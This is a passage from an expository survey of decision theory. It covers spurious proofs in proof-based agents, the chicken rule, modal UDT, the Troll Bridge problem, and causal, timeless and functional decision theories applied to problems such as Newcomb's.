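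The protection against overrated acts also depends on the agent acting on its own conclusions. Soares and Fallenstein imagine their algorithm judging what would be best for another program, which always outputs "low". That program would score 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". The algorithm can prove that the program never outputs "medium". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "medium", it gets 3, and may recommend "medium". The program still outputs "low", so the conditional remains true.

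An agent may also take the right act for a spurious reason. In cousin_it's example with the long calculation, suppose the calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10. Taking the five is then correct, but the agent may take it because of a spurious proof that doesn't calculate the payment. The same proof would have led it to take the five even if the payment had been 10. I therefore think we should call a spurious conditional harmless only for a particular decision. It can still mislead anyone who asks the agent what the other act would have paid, or who reuses the answer after the agent's goals have changed.

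### Doubt about one's own act

An agent should never be quite certain what it will do, because real hardware can fail. *Embedded Agency* argues that this uncertainty often doesn't prevent the error. If the agent is 95% sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem, the same spurious proof can go through within that 95%.

Uncertainty can make the prediction well defined without making it sensible. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that almost always takes an inferior act, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit the agent. Suppose the inferior act is taking the five, and radiation damage would cost the agent 20 dollars. If it takes the ten, it must have been hit, so it expects 10 − 20 = −10 dollars from that act and takes the five. The imagined malfunction makes a good act look bad, whereas the imagined good reason in the roadside example made a dangerous act look safe. Because the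 agent avoids taking the ten, it doesn't discover its mistake.

It makes a difference if the agent really does take each act some of the time. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, a reader called Gurkenglas proposes an agent that chooses a probability $p$ of taking the ten, but must give each bill at least a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. It looks for a proof that its expected payoff is some particular linear function of $p$. The spurious function would be $5-5p$, which values the five at 5 and the ten at 0. If the agent acted on this, it would set $p=\varepsilon$ and expect $5-5\varepsilon$. But it would actually get

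$$5(1-\varepsilon)+10\varepsilon=5+5\varepsilon.$$

Acting on the spurious function would now make it false instead of true, so the Löb argument fails.

Garrabrant answers that this is random exploration rather than uncertainty, and that the same argument can arise from what the agent proves about other parts of the world. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing unless they take the same bill. If the agent can prove that they act alike, its payoff function is $5+5p$. If it can also prove that the twin takes the five, its payoff function is $5-5p$. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting functions defaults to the five. A proof that both take the five would therefore make both take it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent's rule against being certain of its own act doesn't prevent this, because it can still be certain of its twin's.

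Gurkenglas replies that the twin randomizes too, so the agent can't prove either that the twin takes the five or that the two will act alike. If both try to take the ten, they match with probability $1-2\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^2$, and each can expect almost 10 dollars. This defense relies on the twins having separate sources of randomness. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's simulation of it would need to share one, as cousin_it had pointed out in the comments on his 2012 post. If they share a source, the problem's description in effect specifies where the agent's copies are. A random change in the agent's act gives no information about what the simulation did if their sources are separate, and the agent still has to work out by logic how the two are connected.

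## Restrictions on what the agent may prove and act on

The agent that took five dollars instead of ten went wrong because its theory proved that it wouldn't take the ten. Any statement of the form "if the agent takes the ten, it gets X" then follows, whatever X is. Researchers who work on proof-based agents have mostly kept the agent's program in the theory and tried to prevent the theory from proving what the program will do.

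### Ambient control

Vladimir Nesov made an early proposal of this kind, called ambient control, in 2010. The agent reasons in an ordinary mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, with two added symbols, $A$ for the act the agent actually takes and $U$ for the utility that actually results. One group of axioms defines $A$, usually by describing the agent's program, and another defines $U$, usually by describing the world. The two groups generally don't refer to each other. The only connections between them are statements of the form "if $A=X$, then $U=Y$", called moral arguments, which the agent has to prove for itself.

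The $X$ in a moral argument must come from a fixed list of possible actions, which are formulas that the agent can recognize as pieces of text and carry out directly. The list could include "take one box" but not "$A$". Although "$A$" refers to one of the acts on the list, it amounts to "do whatever you actually do", which no one can follow as an instruction.

The agent also must not learn which act $A$ is while it is deliberating. Suppose it can take act 1 or act 2, its theory is consistent, and it proves that $A=2$ with time left to search.

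1. Since $A=2$, "$A=1$" is false, so the agent can prove "if $A=1$, then $U=100{,}000$", whatever act 1 really pays.
2. If it has proved less than 100,000 for act 2, it takes act 1.
3. The theory can follow the agent's program to its end, so it also proves that $A=1$, which makes it inconsistent after all.

Knowing the actual utility would cause the same problem. Suppose the agent knows that $U=1{,}000$ and proves that act 1 yields 500. If it takes act 1, then $U$ is both 1,000 and 500, which is impossible. So it can prove that it doesn't take act 1, and therefore that act 1 yields 100,000.

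Nesov's argument shows that a consistent agent can't have this knowledge and keep searching, but it doesn't give designers a way to ensure a good choice. The value of $A$ follows from the axioms, so Nesov relies on the agent running out of time before deriving it, and he left open how to make this precise. His argument also covers only falsely high predicted payoffs, not the falsely low one that misled the five-and-ten agent.

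Separating the axioms for $A$ from those for $U$ also does not separate prediction from valuation. Since $U$ is already a utility, a moral argument combines what an act leads to with how much the agent wants it. If the agent's program picks the act with the highest proved utility, the axioms that describe the program also bring the agent's ranking into the theory. The spurious proof about the ten dollars started from the premise that the program picks acts this way.

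### Playing chicken

Nesov later found a way to keep the agent ignorant of its own act. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he states the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Before comparing acts, the agent checks whether its theory proves that the agent won't take a particular act. If so, the agent takes that act at once. Decision theorists call this playing chicken with the universe.

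If the theory proves that the agent won't take the first act it checks, the agent's code makes it take that act. The theory can also prove that this proof exists and that the code contains this rule, so it proves that the agent takes the act. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that the agent won't take the first act it checks.

For later acts, consistency isn't quite enough. The agent reaches the second act only if the theory hasn't refuted the first, and the theory can't prove that it hasn't, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. But if the theory did refute the second act and not the first, the agent would take the second, and the theory would have proved something false. So a *sound* theory can't refute any act. (Slepnev's post originally said that a refutation would make the theory inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction.)

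Suppose the five-and-ten agent follows the rule and checks the ten first. Suppose also that the spurious statement $S$, "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$", is provable.

1. From the world's code, the theory also proves "if $A=10$, then $U=10$".
2. Taking the ten would then pay both 0 and 10, so the theory proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. The agent plays chicken and takes the ten.
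4. It gets 10 dollars, so $S$ is false.

Without the rule, a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true, which is the condition Löb's theorem requires. The rule makes $S$ false if it is proved, so a sound theory doesn't prove $S$. The agent is left with the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

This also fixes the swap test failure in that problem. Whether the agent values getting nothing at 0 or at 7, it now proves that taking the ten pays 10 dollars and can't prove any other amount. The theory still describes how the agent ranks outcomes, but the agent can no longer use that ranking in a proof to deduce what it will do.

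Under this rule, Drescher's agent, standing between the fruit and the cliff, would walk off the cliff if its theory proved that it wouldn't. This can't happen if the theory is sound, but it could if the designer made a mistake in the axioms, in which case an agent without the rule might be preferable.

### An agent with a halting oracle

A real program can check only for refutations up to some length, and it may miss a longer one. Slepnev removes the limit by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. If a program searches for a proof of a statement and stops only when it finds one, asking whether it stops is the same as asking whether a proof exists. No computer could do this in general, but it makes the agent simple to describe:

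```
1. For each act a: if the theory proves that A is not a, take a.
2. For each act a: find a u such that the theory proves
   "if A = a, then U = u". If some act has no such u, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest u.
```

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the theory proved both that taking one box pays 1,000,000 dollars, which is correct, and that it pays 42. These payoffs contradict each other, so the theory would also prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would respond by taking one box, which would make the theory unsound. A sound theory therefore proves only one payoff for each act, and the order in which the agent looks for proofs doesn't matter. The theory itself can't prove that no other payoff is provable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so by proving that something is unprovable, the theory would prove its own consistency.

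Slepnev values this agent because it gives "the best act" a precise meaning in a deterministic world. The agent takes whichever act its theory proves to be best, if there is one. In many cases the theory proves no act best. For example, two agents with different programs or payoffs may be unable to prove what follows from their acts, and Slepnev says in the comments that he has no good account of such games.

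Nesov at first hoped that the rule could turn any theory of the actual world into consistent theories of what would follow from each act. He later decided that this was less interesting than it looked, because one could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the theory can't analyze. But this replacement requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, including any inside a predictor, which was the hard part of the problem.

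A reader suggested instead that the agent ignore any conditional "if $P$, then $Q$" whose shortest proof works by proving that $P$ is false or that $Q$ is true. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Whether the agent behaved well would then depend on details of how it lists its proofs.

### Chicken by search order

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) asked whether a proof-based agent can do without the chicken rule. His agent has an oracle and, for each act, a list of possible payoffs. It goes down each list, stores the first payoff that its theory proves for that act, and takes the act with the highest stored payoff.

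The agent always stores either the true payoff or the first one on the list. If the theory proves a wrong payoff for an act, it also proves the right one, and the two together refute the act. The theory then proves every payoff for that act, so the agent stores the first on the list.

Suppose the list for the ten-dollar bill is 0, 5, 10, and the list for the five begins with 5. If the theory proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would store 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. Such a proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem it exists. But if both lists begin with 10, the same proof would make the agent store 10 for the ten and take it. That would contradict the proof's conclusion, so a sound theory contains no such proof.

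Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is guaranteed to choose the best act, whatever the acts really pay, if and only if every list starts with the best possible payoff. This is another form of the chicken rule, because if the theory proves that the agent won't take an act, that act appears to pay the maximum and the agent takes it. His result covers only agents built in this way, and he calls it "some small evidence" that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to severely limit their self-knowledge.

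He doesn't much like the rule. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. In the natural version, the agent takes any act that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this might only make the act's probability infinitely small.

### Agents in provability logic

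Provability logic lets us study these agents without writing out any proofs. It treats $\Box$, read as "Peano arithmetic proves that", as a symbol with a few rules, including Löb's theorem. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate a program with an oracle into a formula of this logic. A mechanical procedure can then work out what the program does.

Take a world that pays 10 for act 1 and 5 for act 2, and an agent that takes act 1 if and only if it can prove that act 1 pays 10. Let $A$ now mean "the agent takes act 1" and $U$ mean "the payoff is 10". Then

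$$U\leftrightarrow A,\qquad A\leftrightarrow\Box(A\to U).$$

Replacing $U$ with $A$ gives $A\leftrightarrow\Box(A\to A)$. Since $A\to A$ is provable, $A$ is true, and the agent takes act 1.

The formula for $A$ mentions $A$ itself, but provability logic guarantees that it has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, when every mention of $A$ on the right-hand side is inside a box. In terms of programs, the world can run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the world. If the agent also ran the world, the calculation would never end.

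For more acts and outcomes, the standard agent of this kind is modal UDT. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each act in turn, whether the theory proves that the act leads to that outcome. It takes the first act with such a proof. If there is none, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if it never finds a proof, it takes a default act. It needs no separate chicken rule, because if the theory proved that the agent doesn't take some act, it would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome.

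### Problems where only the act matters

A decision problem is *extensional* if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The five-and-ten problem is extensional, and so is Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's program to see what it does. If the predictor instead looks for a proof that the agent will take one box, the problem may not be extensional, because two agents could both take one box even though only one of them provably does.

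Benja Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement that, when added to Peano arithmetic, makes modal UDT choose optimally. The statement lists the outcome of each act, which lets the agent prove that the best act leads to the best attainable outcome. The agent can't first prove that some act leads to an even better outcome. If it did, it would take that act, and because the theory is sound, the act would lead to that outcome, which is impossible because no act leads to anything better than the best attainable outcome.

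The added statement is a dependence model that someone else has supplied. Fallenstein defines it by what would happen to simple agents that always take a given act without reasoning, so no ranking of outcomes influences it. The theorem shows that modal UDT can use such a model well, but not where an agent should get one.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* needs a weaker assumption, that the theory can prove which act a rival decision procedure takes and what outcome the rival gets. In an extensional problem, any agent that takes the same act gets the same outcome, so modal UDT can prove that it would too. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down, so it does at least as well as any rival whose act and outcome it can prove. A comment on the post adds that a strong enough statement of consistency can serve as the extra axiom, so the axiom needn't describe the problem. The statement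 is that arithmetic proves no contradiction, that it doesn't prove that it proves one, and so on for enough levels. The result also holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

No single agent does best on every extensional problem. For any decision procedure, one can build a world that computes what the procedure would do there and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else. The procedure gets the second-best outcome, while some agent that always takes the same action does better. This may be only weak evidence against the procedure, since getting the best outcome in effect requires answering a question slightly too hard for it. A version of modal UDT with a stronger consistency axiom can answer that question and get the best outcome.

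Problems that are not extensional set a stricter limit. Suppose one world gives a good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes act 1, and another does so if and only if arithmetic proves that the agent takes act 2. An agent can succeed in either world by always taking the act that world rewards, but no modal agent can succeed in both. Arithmetic can prove that if it were inconsistent, and so proved everything, all the agent's searches would succeed and the agent would act the same way in both worlds. If the agent succeeded in both, arithmetic would also prove that the agent acts differently in them. Arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent theory of this kind.

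### Refutations through a correlated fact

Critics of the chicken rule have looked for spurious proofs that don't mention the agent's act until the last step. For example, an agent might always picture the number on a bill just before taking it, and never picture two numbers. Someone proves from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5. Taking the ten would require it to picture a 10 as well, which is impossible, so any payoff for taking the ten can be proved. The critics say the chicken rule doesn't block this proof, because nobody first proved which bill the agent would take. A predictor's forecast could replace the mental picture if the scans were enough to prove what the forecast will be.

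This objection doesn't affect an agent with an oracle. The facts about the picture together imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, so a theory that proved them all would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would then take it, which would make the theory unsound. If the theory is sound, at least one of those facts must therefore be unprovable, most likely the one about what the agent will picture.

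A program with a limited search is more vulnerable because it might prove that taking the ten has a bad payoff, then stop searching before it proves that it won't take the ten. Its designer could let it search longer for proofs that it won't take an action than for proofs about payoffs. That would be enough here, where the proof that it won't take the ten needs only one more step. But if it takes a long calculation to show that two facts conflict, no fixed amount of extra search is sure to be enough.

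The critics also complain that the chicken rule only avoids one contradiction and doesn't define what it would mean for an agent that takes the five to have taken the ten instead.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule ensures that each of the agent's possible acts is consistent with its theory. But Fallenstein noticed something odd about the situations in which the agent takes an act that it in fact avoids. In these situations, the theory has proved that the agent won't take the act, and the agent takes it because of the chicken rule. A sound theory never proves such a falsehood, but it can't prove that it never does. So when the agent works out what would happen if it took the act, it considers only cases in which its own logic has failed.

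This makes no difference if the act would have the same value in those cases. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which it does. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Wading is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10, and being blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, a reason is dumb if it rests on an inconsistent theory, so the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, crossing would be safe.

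The agent takes the act for which it has proved the highest utility. Arithmetic can carry out the following argument about it:

1. Suppose the theory proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and the agent crosses anyway.
2. Wading provably gives 0, so the agent must have crossed because the theory also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. The theory has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. It follows that crossing provably gives 10, and the theory can work out from the agent's code that it therefore does cross. So the theory is inconsistent.
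4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if the theory proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", that statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves it.
6. The agent finds the proof and wades.

Wading is a reasonable choice for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its theory is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's reason for wading. The agent should be unsure what would happen on the bridge, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

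The prediction also depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a second agent values being blown up at 5. If its theory proved that crossing would blow it up, it would cross, because 5 is better than 0. Given its values, this would be a good reason to cross and no sign of inconsistency, so the bridge would stay up and the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore can't prove that the bridge would blow up under the second agent, although it can prove this about the first, even though the troll follows the same rule in both cases. The chicken rule made predictions independent of the agent's values in the five-and-ten problem, but here the swap test fails again.

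Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is broken. Both agents add the act to what they know, as if they had observed it, and look at what follows.

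### Weighing the risk

A reader called sauer replied that an agent that was confident but not certain that it was consistent would cross. If it thought there was a 1% chance that its logic was broken, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski's post includes a probabilistic version in which this doesn't work. The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes and one to anything its logic proves. If either crossing or wading has probability zero, the agent takes that act. Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and wades if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero.

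Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses. The agent was certain of the −10, so it can't have crossed because of the expected utility. Crossing must have had probability zero, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. As before, this means that if it is provable that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, however likely it thinks it is to be consistent. It would give up the 10 on the other side even if the explosion gave −0.000001 instead of −10.

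Unlike a real agent, this one knows every consequence of its beliefs. But Demski argues that an agent with limited knowledge has the same problem once it finds the proof, if it accepts the proofs it finds. He describes an agent that learns by logical induction, a method for improving one's probabilities for mathematical statements over time. It may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. Occasional random crossings don't help, because the troll counts randomness as a dumb reason to cross and punishes it. Starting out optimistic doesn't help either, although it is enough for a simpler learner that never reasons about its own program.

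### Other replies

A commenter, Stuart, points out that the argument depends on what the agent does when it has no reason to prefer either act. If it crossed by default, crossing would no longer show that anything had gone wrong. Demski answers that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a tie. The troll then starts to resemble the worlds built to defeat one particular procedure. But Demski is less concerned with the lost 10 than with the circular reasoning by which the agent concludes that an act is bad because taking it would show that the agent is insane.

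Another reply is that Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to real programs, because a program with finite memory can prove only finitely many statements and so can't prove everything that Peano arithmetic can. But Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), so finite resources alone don't guarantee safety.

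An agent could also treat a proof as evidence that raises its confidence in a statement without making it certain. This can block the step from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad". Demski finds the approach unprincipled. An agent that trusts its proofs more has more accurate beliefs, and no principle of good belief justifies limiting that trust, even though more trust leads to worse choices at the bridge.

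Some readers see nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. They argue that if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its theory was consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player has to work out what position a move leads to before she decides whether only a lunatic would play it. If she starts by assuming that playing it would mean she was mad, she may expect to play the rest of the game badly and reject the move for that reason. The move would then look mad only because she was going to reject it.

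Demski doesn't think that researchers can drop the chicken rule, because spurious proofs would return in much more common problems, such as the choice between five and ten dollars. Judging conditionals by the length of their proofs doesn't help either, and Troll Bridge was first devised as a counterexample to that approach. He considers the possibility that the problem is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to it. He admits that the principle behind the chess example wouldn't get an agent across the bridge, but it does imply that the agent is wrong to be certain of an explosion.

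## Restrictions on the structure of the agent's model

The agent at the troll's bridge added "I cross" to its beliefs, as if it had observed the act, and then worked out what must have led to it. Rules about proofs don't stop an agent from doing this. Other proposals change the agent's model of the world so that supposing an act gives it no information about what came before.

### Weights that don't depend on the act

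David Lewis's 1981 version of CDT does this with dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each hypothesis is a complete account of how the agent's present choice would, and would not, affect whatever matters to it. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it gives each one, $K_i$, a probability and scores an act by

$$V(a)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i\wedge a).$$

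The act appears in the utility but not in the weight $P(K_i)$.

Suppose the agent has looked at the road and seen that it isn't clear. Leaving out finer detail, it has two hypotheses about what would happen if it crossed. Either it would get across safely or a car would hit it. Given its evidence, these have probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.98. Crossing scores 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 100, or about −98, and waiting scores 0.

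In Lewis's formula, the agent fixes the weights before it supposes any act, so a guess about whether it would have crossed by a slip or for a good reason can't change them. The armored robot would use the same weights, so the two agents pass the swap test. The formula also works for an agent that is certain it won't cross, because the calculation does not require dividing by the probability of crossing.

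Stalnaker had used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I flipped this coin, it would land heads". The encyclopedia explains that this fails if neither that conditional nor the one about tails is true, because their probabilities then don't add up to 1. The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoided the difficulty by separating factors the act can't influence, $K_i$, from factors it may influence, $C_j$:

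$$V(a)=\sum_i P(K_i)\sum_j P(C_j\mid K_i\wedge a)\,U(C_j\wedge K_i\wedge a).$$

The traffic belongs among the $K_i$, so its probability stays at 0.02. But the inner probability is an ordinary conditional probability, so the act still counts as evidence there. Suppose the act is stepping off the curb, and one of the $C_j$ is that the agent then stops halfway. If the agent is certain that it won't step off, the inner probability of stopping halfway may be undefined. Listing the agent's reasons among the $K_i$ stops it from imagining a good reason that it doesn't have. But it must then predict what it would do after stepping off for no good reason, which is the difficulty Schwarz raised about the cliff edge.

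### Cutting the arrows into the act

Pearl's version of CDT uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each variable has a probability given its direct causes, and the probability of everything together is the product. For the road, let $T$ be the traffic, $L$ how the road looks, $A$ the act and $O$ the outcome. Then

$$P(T,L,A,O)=P(T)\,P(L\mid T)\,P(A\mid L)\,P(O\mid T,A).$$

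An intervention, written $do(A=\text{cross})$, sets the act by hand. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the general rule, which is to drop the factor for the variable that one sets and keep all the others:

$$P(T,L,O\mid do(A=\text{cross}))=P(T)\,P(L\mid T)\,P(O\mid T,\text{cross}).$$

The missing factor, $P(A\mid L)$, is the agent's rule of choice, and it is the only place where the agent's ranking of outcomes affects this model. It also caused the 0/0 earlier, because an agent that never crosses an unclear road has $P(\text{cross}\mid\text{not clear})=0$. Without it, supposing the act leaves the probability where the evidence put it:

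$$P(\text{safe}\mid do(\text{cross}),\text{not clear})=P(\text{safe}\mid\text{not clear})\approx0.02.$$

For an agent that hasn't looked, the same method gives 0.3, whereas treating the act as evidence gave 0.98. For the agent with the unnoticed urge, conditioning on the act gave a probability of 0.92 every time, because faint sounds of safe traffic had prompted its past crossings. Intervening removes the arrow from the urge to the act, so the probability is 0.02 and the agent waits.

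Pearl adds that if conditional probabilities were the right ones to use, it would make sense to tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He thinks research on causal inference has settled what should replace conditional probabilities.

An agent can learn the probabilities it needs from an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe one in which an experimenter finds similar agents facing the same decision, assigns their acts at random and records what happens. In the road example, this would mean pushing people off the curb regardless of traffic. Watching pedestrians wouldn't be enough, since hardly anyone steps off when the road doesn't look clear. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must not foresee the random assignment. Taking both boxes then gives better results, as it did with random exploration, but those results are little guide to what happens when an agent decides to take both.

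Yudkowsky (2010) shows in *Timeless Decision Theory* how this can cost a CDT agent money. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box on 63 of 100 earlier occasions, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.63 to the box being full, whatever the agent does. Besides the usual two options, the agent can press a button that takes both boxes and stakes 100 dollars on a bet that returns 500 dollars if the opaque box is full. It expects to gain 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 dollars from the bet, so it presses the button. But the predictor has foreseen that the agent would take both boxes, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty and the agent loses its stake.

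The bet is part of the act, so the agent can't take both boxes first and revise its estimate afterwards. To avoid the loss, it has to work out beforehand that it will take both boxes, and lower its estimate from 0.63. It then sets its weights partly by predicting its own choice, and that choice depends on what it wants.

### No probabilities for one's own acts

A stricter rule forbids such predictions. Spohn and Levi held that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) describes graphs with nodes for acts and nodes for occurrences, in which the agent has beliefs only about the occurrences. Spohn identifies these with the graphs that Pearl obtains by cutting arrows, although Pearl starts with the causes of the act and removes their influence, whereas Spohn never includes them. An agent with such a model can't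 infer that it would probably have had a good reason to cross, because it has no view about how likely any reason would make it to cross.

One argument for the ban is that if having a probability means being disposed to bet at certain odds, an agent has no probabilities for her own acts. The student from the first example values studying at 70 and skipping at 30. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs 5 and pays 50 if she skips. Taking the bet and skipping is worth 30 − 5 + 50 = 75, more than the 70 from studying, so she takes the bet and skips, however sure she was that she would study. The bets she accepts show how much she minds skipping, not how likely she thought it was. Defenders of the ban add that she doesn't need probabilities for her own acts, since the formula for an act's value doesn't include the probability of any act.

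Joyce and the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reject the ban. The betting argument may show only that bets are a bad way to measure this belief. A flatmate can form a view about whether the student will study, and the student has at least as much evidence. She may also need a forecast for other plans, such as whether to lend someone her desk. The button with the side bet is a bigger problem for the ban, because the forecast affects the choice itself. An agent with no idea whether it will take both boxes has no reason to lower the 0.63.

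A weaker rule is enough to keep the traffic at 0.02. An agent may forecast its act and use the forecast as evidence, provided that it uses the same weights for every act it then considers, as Lewis's formula does.

### A node for the decision

Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that these graphs leave out the decision that causes the act. His reflexive decision graphs add a node for it, representing the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

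He introduces them with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scan checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on drinking the toxin. Someone who decides only at noon has no reason to drink, because the scan is over. But if she decides before midnight and keeps to her decision, that decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. She can compare being sick with 10,000 dollars against being well without it, so she decides to drink.

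If one leaves the decision out of this graph, the drinking and the scan are still connected. Spohn draws this connection as an arrow from the drinking back to the earlier scan, which he calls a "shadow arrow". It represents the common cause of the drinking and the scan, and doesn't mean that drinking affects the past.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The philosopher Ellery Eells supposed that an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. On this view, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from its act, so it should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision itself influences the prediction, in which case the agent should decide to take one box. Spohn regards this as an application of CDT because every arrow in the full graph is causal.

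The timing is a difficulty, because people seem to decide only once they are standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn replies that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it, and that the agent discovers this commitment by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

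In Spohn's graphs, the traffic influences the decision through what the agent sees, but the decision doesn't influence the traffic. Deciding to cross therefore leaves the probability of safety at 0.02, and the mistake at the roadside doesn't recur. Spohn makes the same distinction for smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke, but if the desire itself caused the cancer, a rational person would try not to have it.

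### Setting the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) also intervenes on something behind the act, namely the result of the calculation by which the agent chooses. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows the exact physical state of each, but hasn't done the multiplication, is unsure what either will display. If she hears that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she can conclude that the one on Venus does too. A standard causal graph can't represent this inference, because she already knows everything about the calculators' past that could connect them. Yudkowsky adds a node for the answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

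The agent's own calculation gets a node of this kind. Let $C$ be its output and $R$ what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. In the notation used above, TDT chooses

$$\arg\max_a\;\sum_o U(o)\,P\bigl(o\mid do(C=a),R\bigr).$$

As in CDT, the formula multiplies probabilities by utilities. But the utility function $U$ also enters the probability through $C$, which is the output of this same formula. Deriving $C$ from its utilities would require the agent to run the calculation it was already running, and so on without end. The intervention avoids this regress by setting $C$ to each act in turn without deriving it. The agent therefore never considers what would have made crossing the best option, which is how it came to imagine a safe road.

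The cars aren't computing $C$, so setting it to "cross" leaves the probability of safety at 0.02. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is computing $C$, or something that reliably matches it, so setting $C$ to "one box" makes the opaque box very likely to be full. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function. Drescher needed a principle of this kind, which covers the link between the agent's choice and the money but not the link between crossing and safety. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is a later statement of the same approach. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act.

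Because goals are an input, changing them can affect what the agent should predict. Suppose two agents with the same program and the same goals play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 dollars if both defect. Each treats the other's choice as determined by the same function as its own, so it cooperates. If someone then changes one agent's goals, the two are less similar and may no longer act alike, so the agent with new goals should be less sure what the other will do.

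In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky points out that the EDT and CDT formulas contain the same utilities, and concludes that the dispute is "purely over probability assignments" rather than over goals. This fits separation well. But he also argues that nobody can observe what would have followed from an act the agent didn't take, so one should choose a rule for such predictions that brings good results. Payoffs then help to determine the dependence model, although only once, when someone chooses the rule. An agent could use the same rule whatever it wanted, so it could pass the swap test. It would still fall short of full separation, which requires evidence and logic to settle the model.

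Yudkowsky does offer something closer to evidence. If a TDT agent takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, it finds 1,000 dollars, as it predicted, because the predictor foresaw the experiment. If a CDT agent tries taking only the box it expects to be empty, it finds a million. He suggests that the CDT side could reply that a fair test needs some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the button for one box. The CDT agent would then get nothing, as it predicted. Each side's experiment confirms its own theory, so experiments can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree on what counts as trying the other act.

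### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that the output of an FDT agent's function is a mathematical fact. If the function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" means supposing something mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood. It would follow that if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square. These conditionals are spurious, like the ones that misled the proof-based agents.

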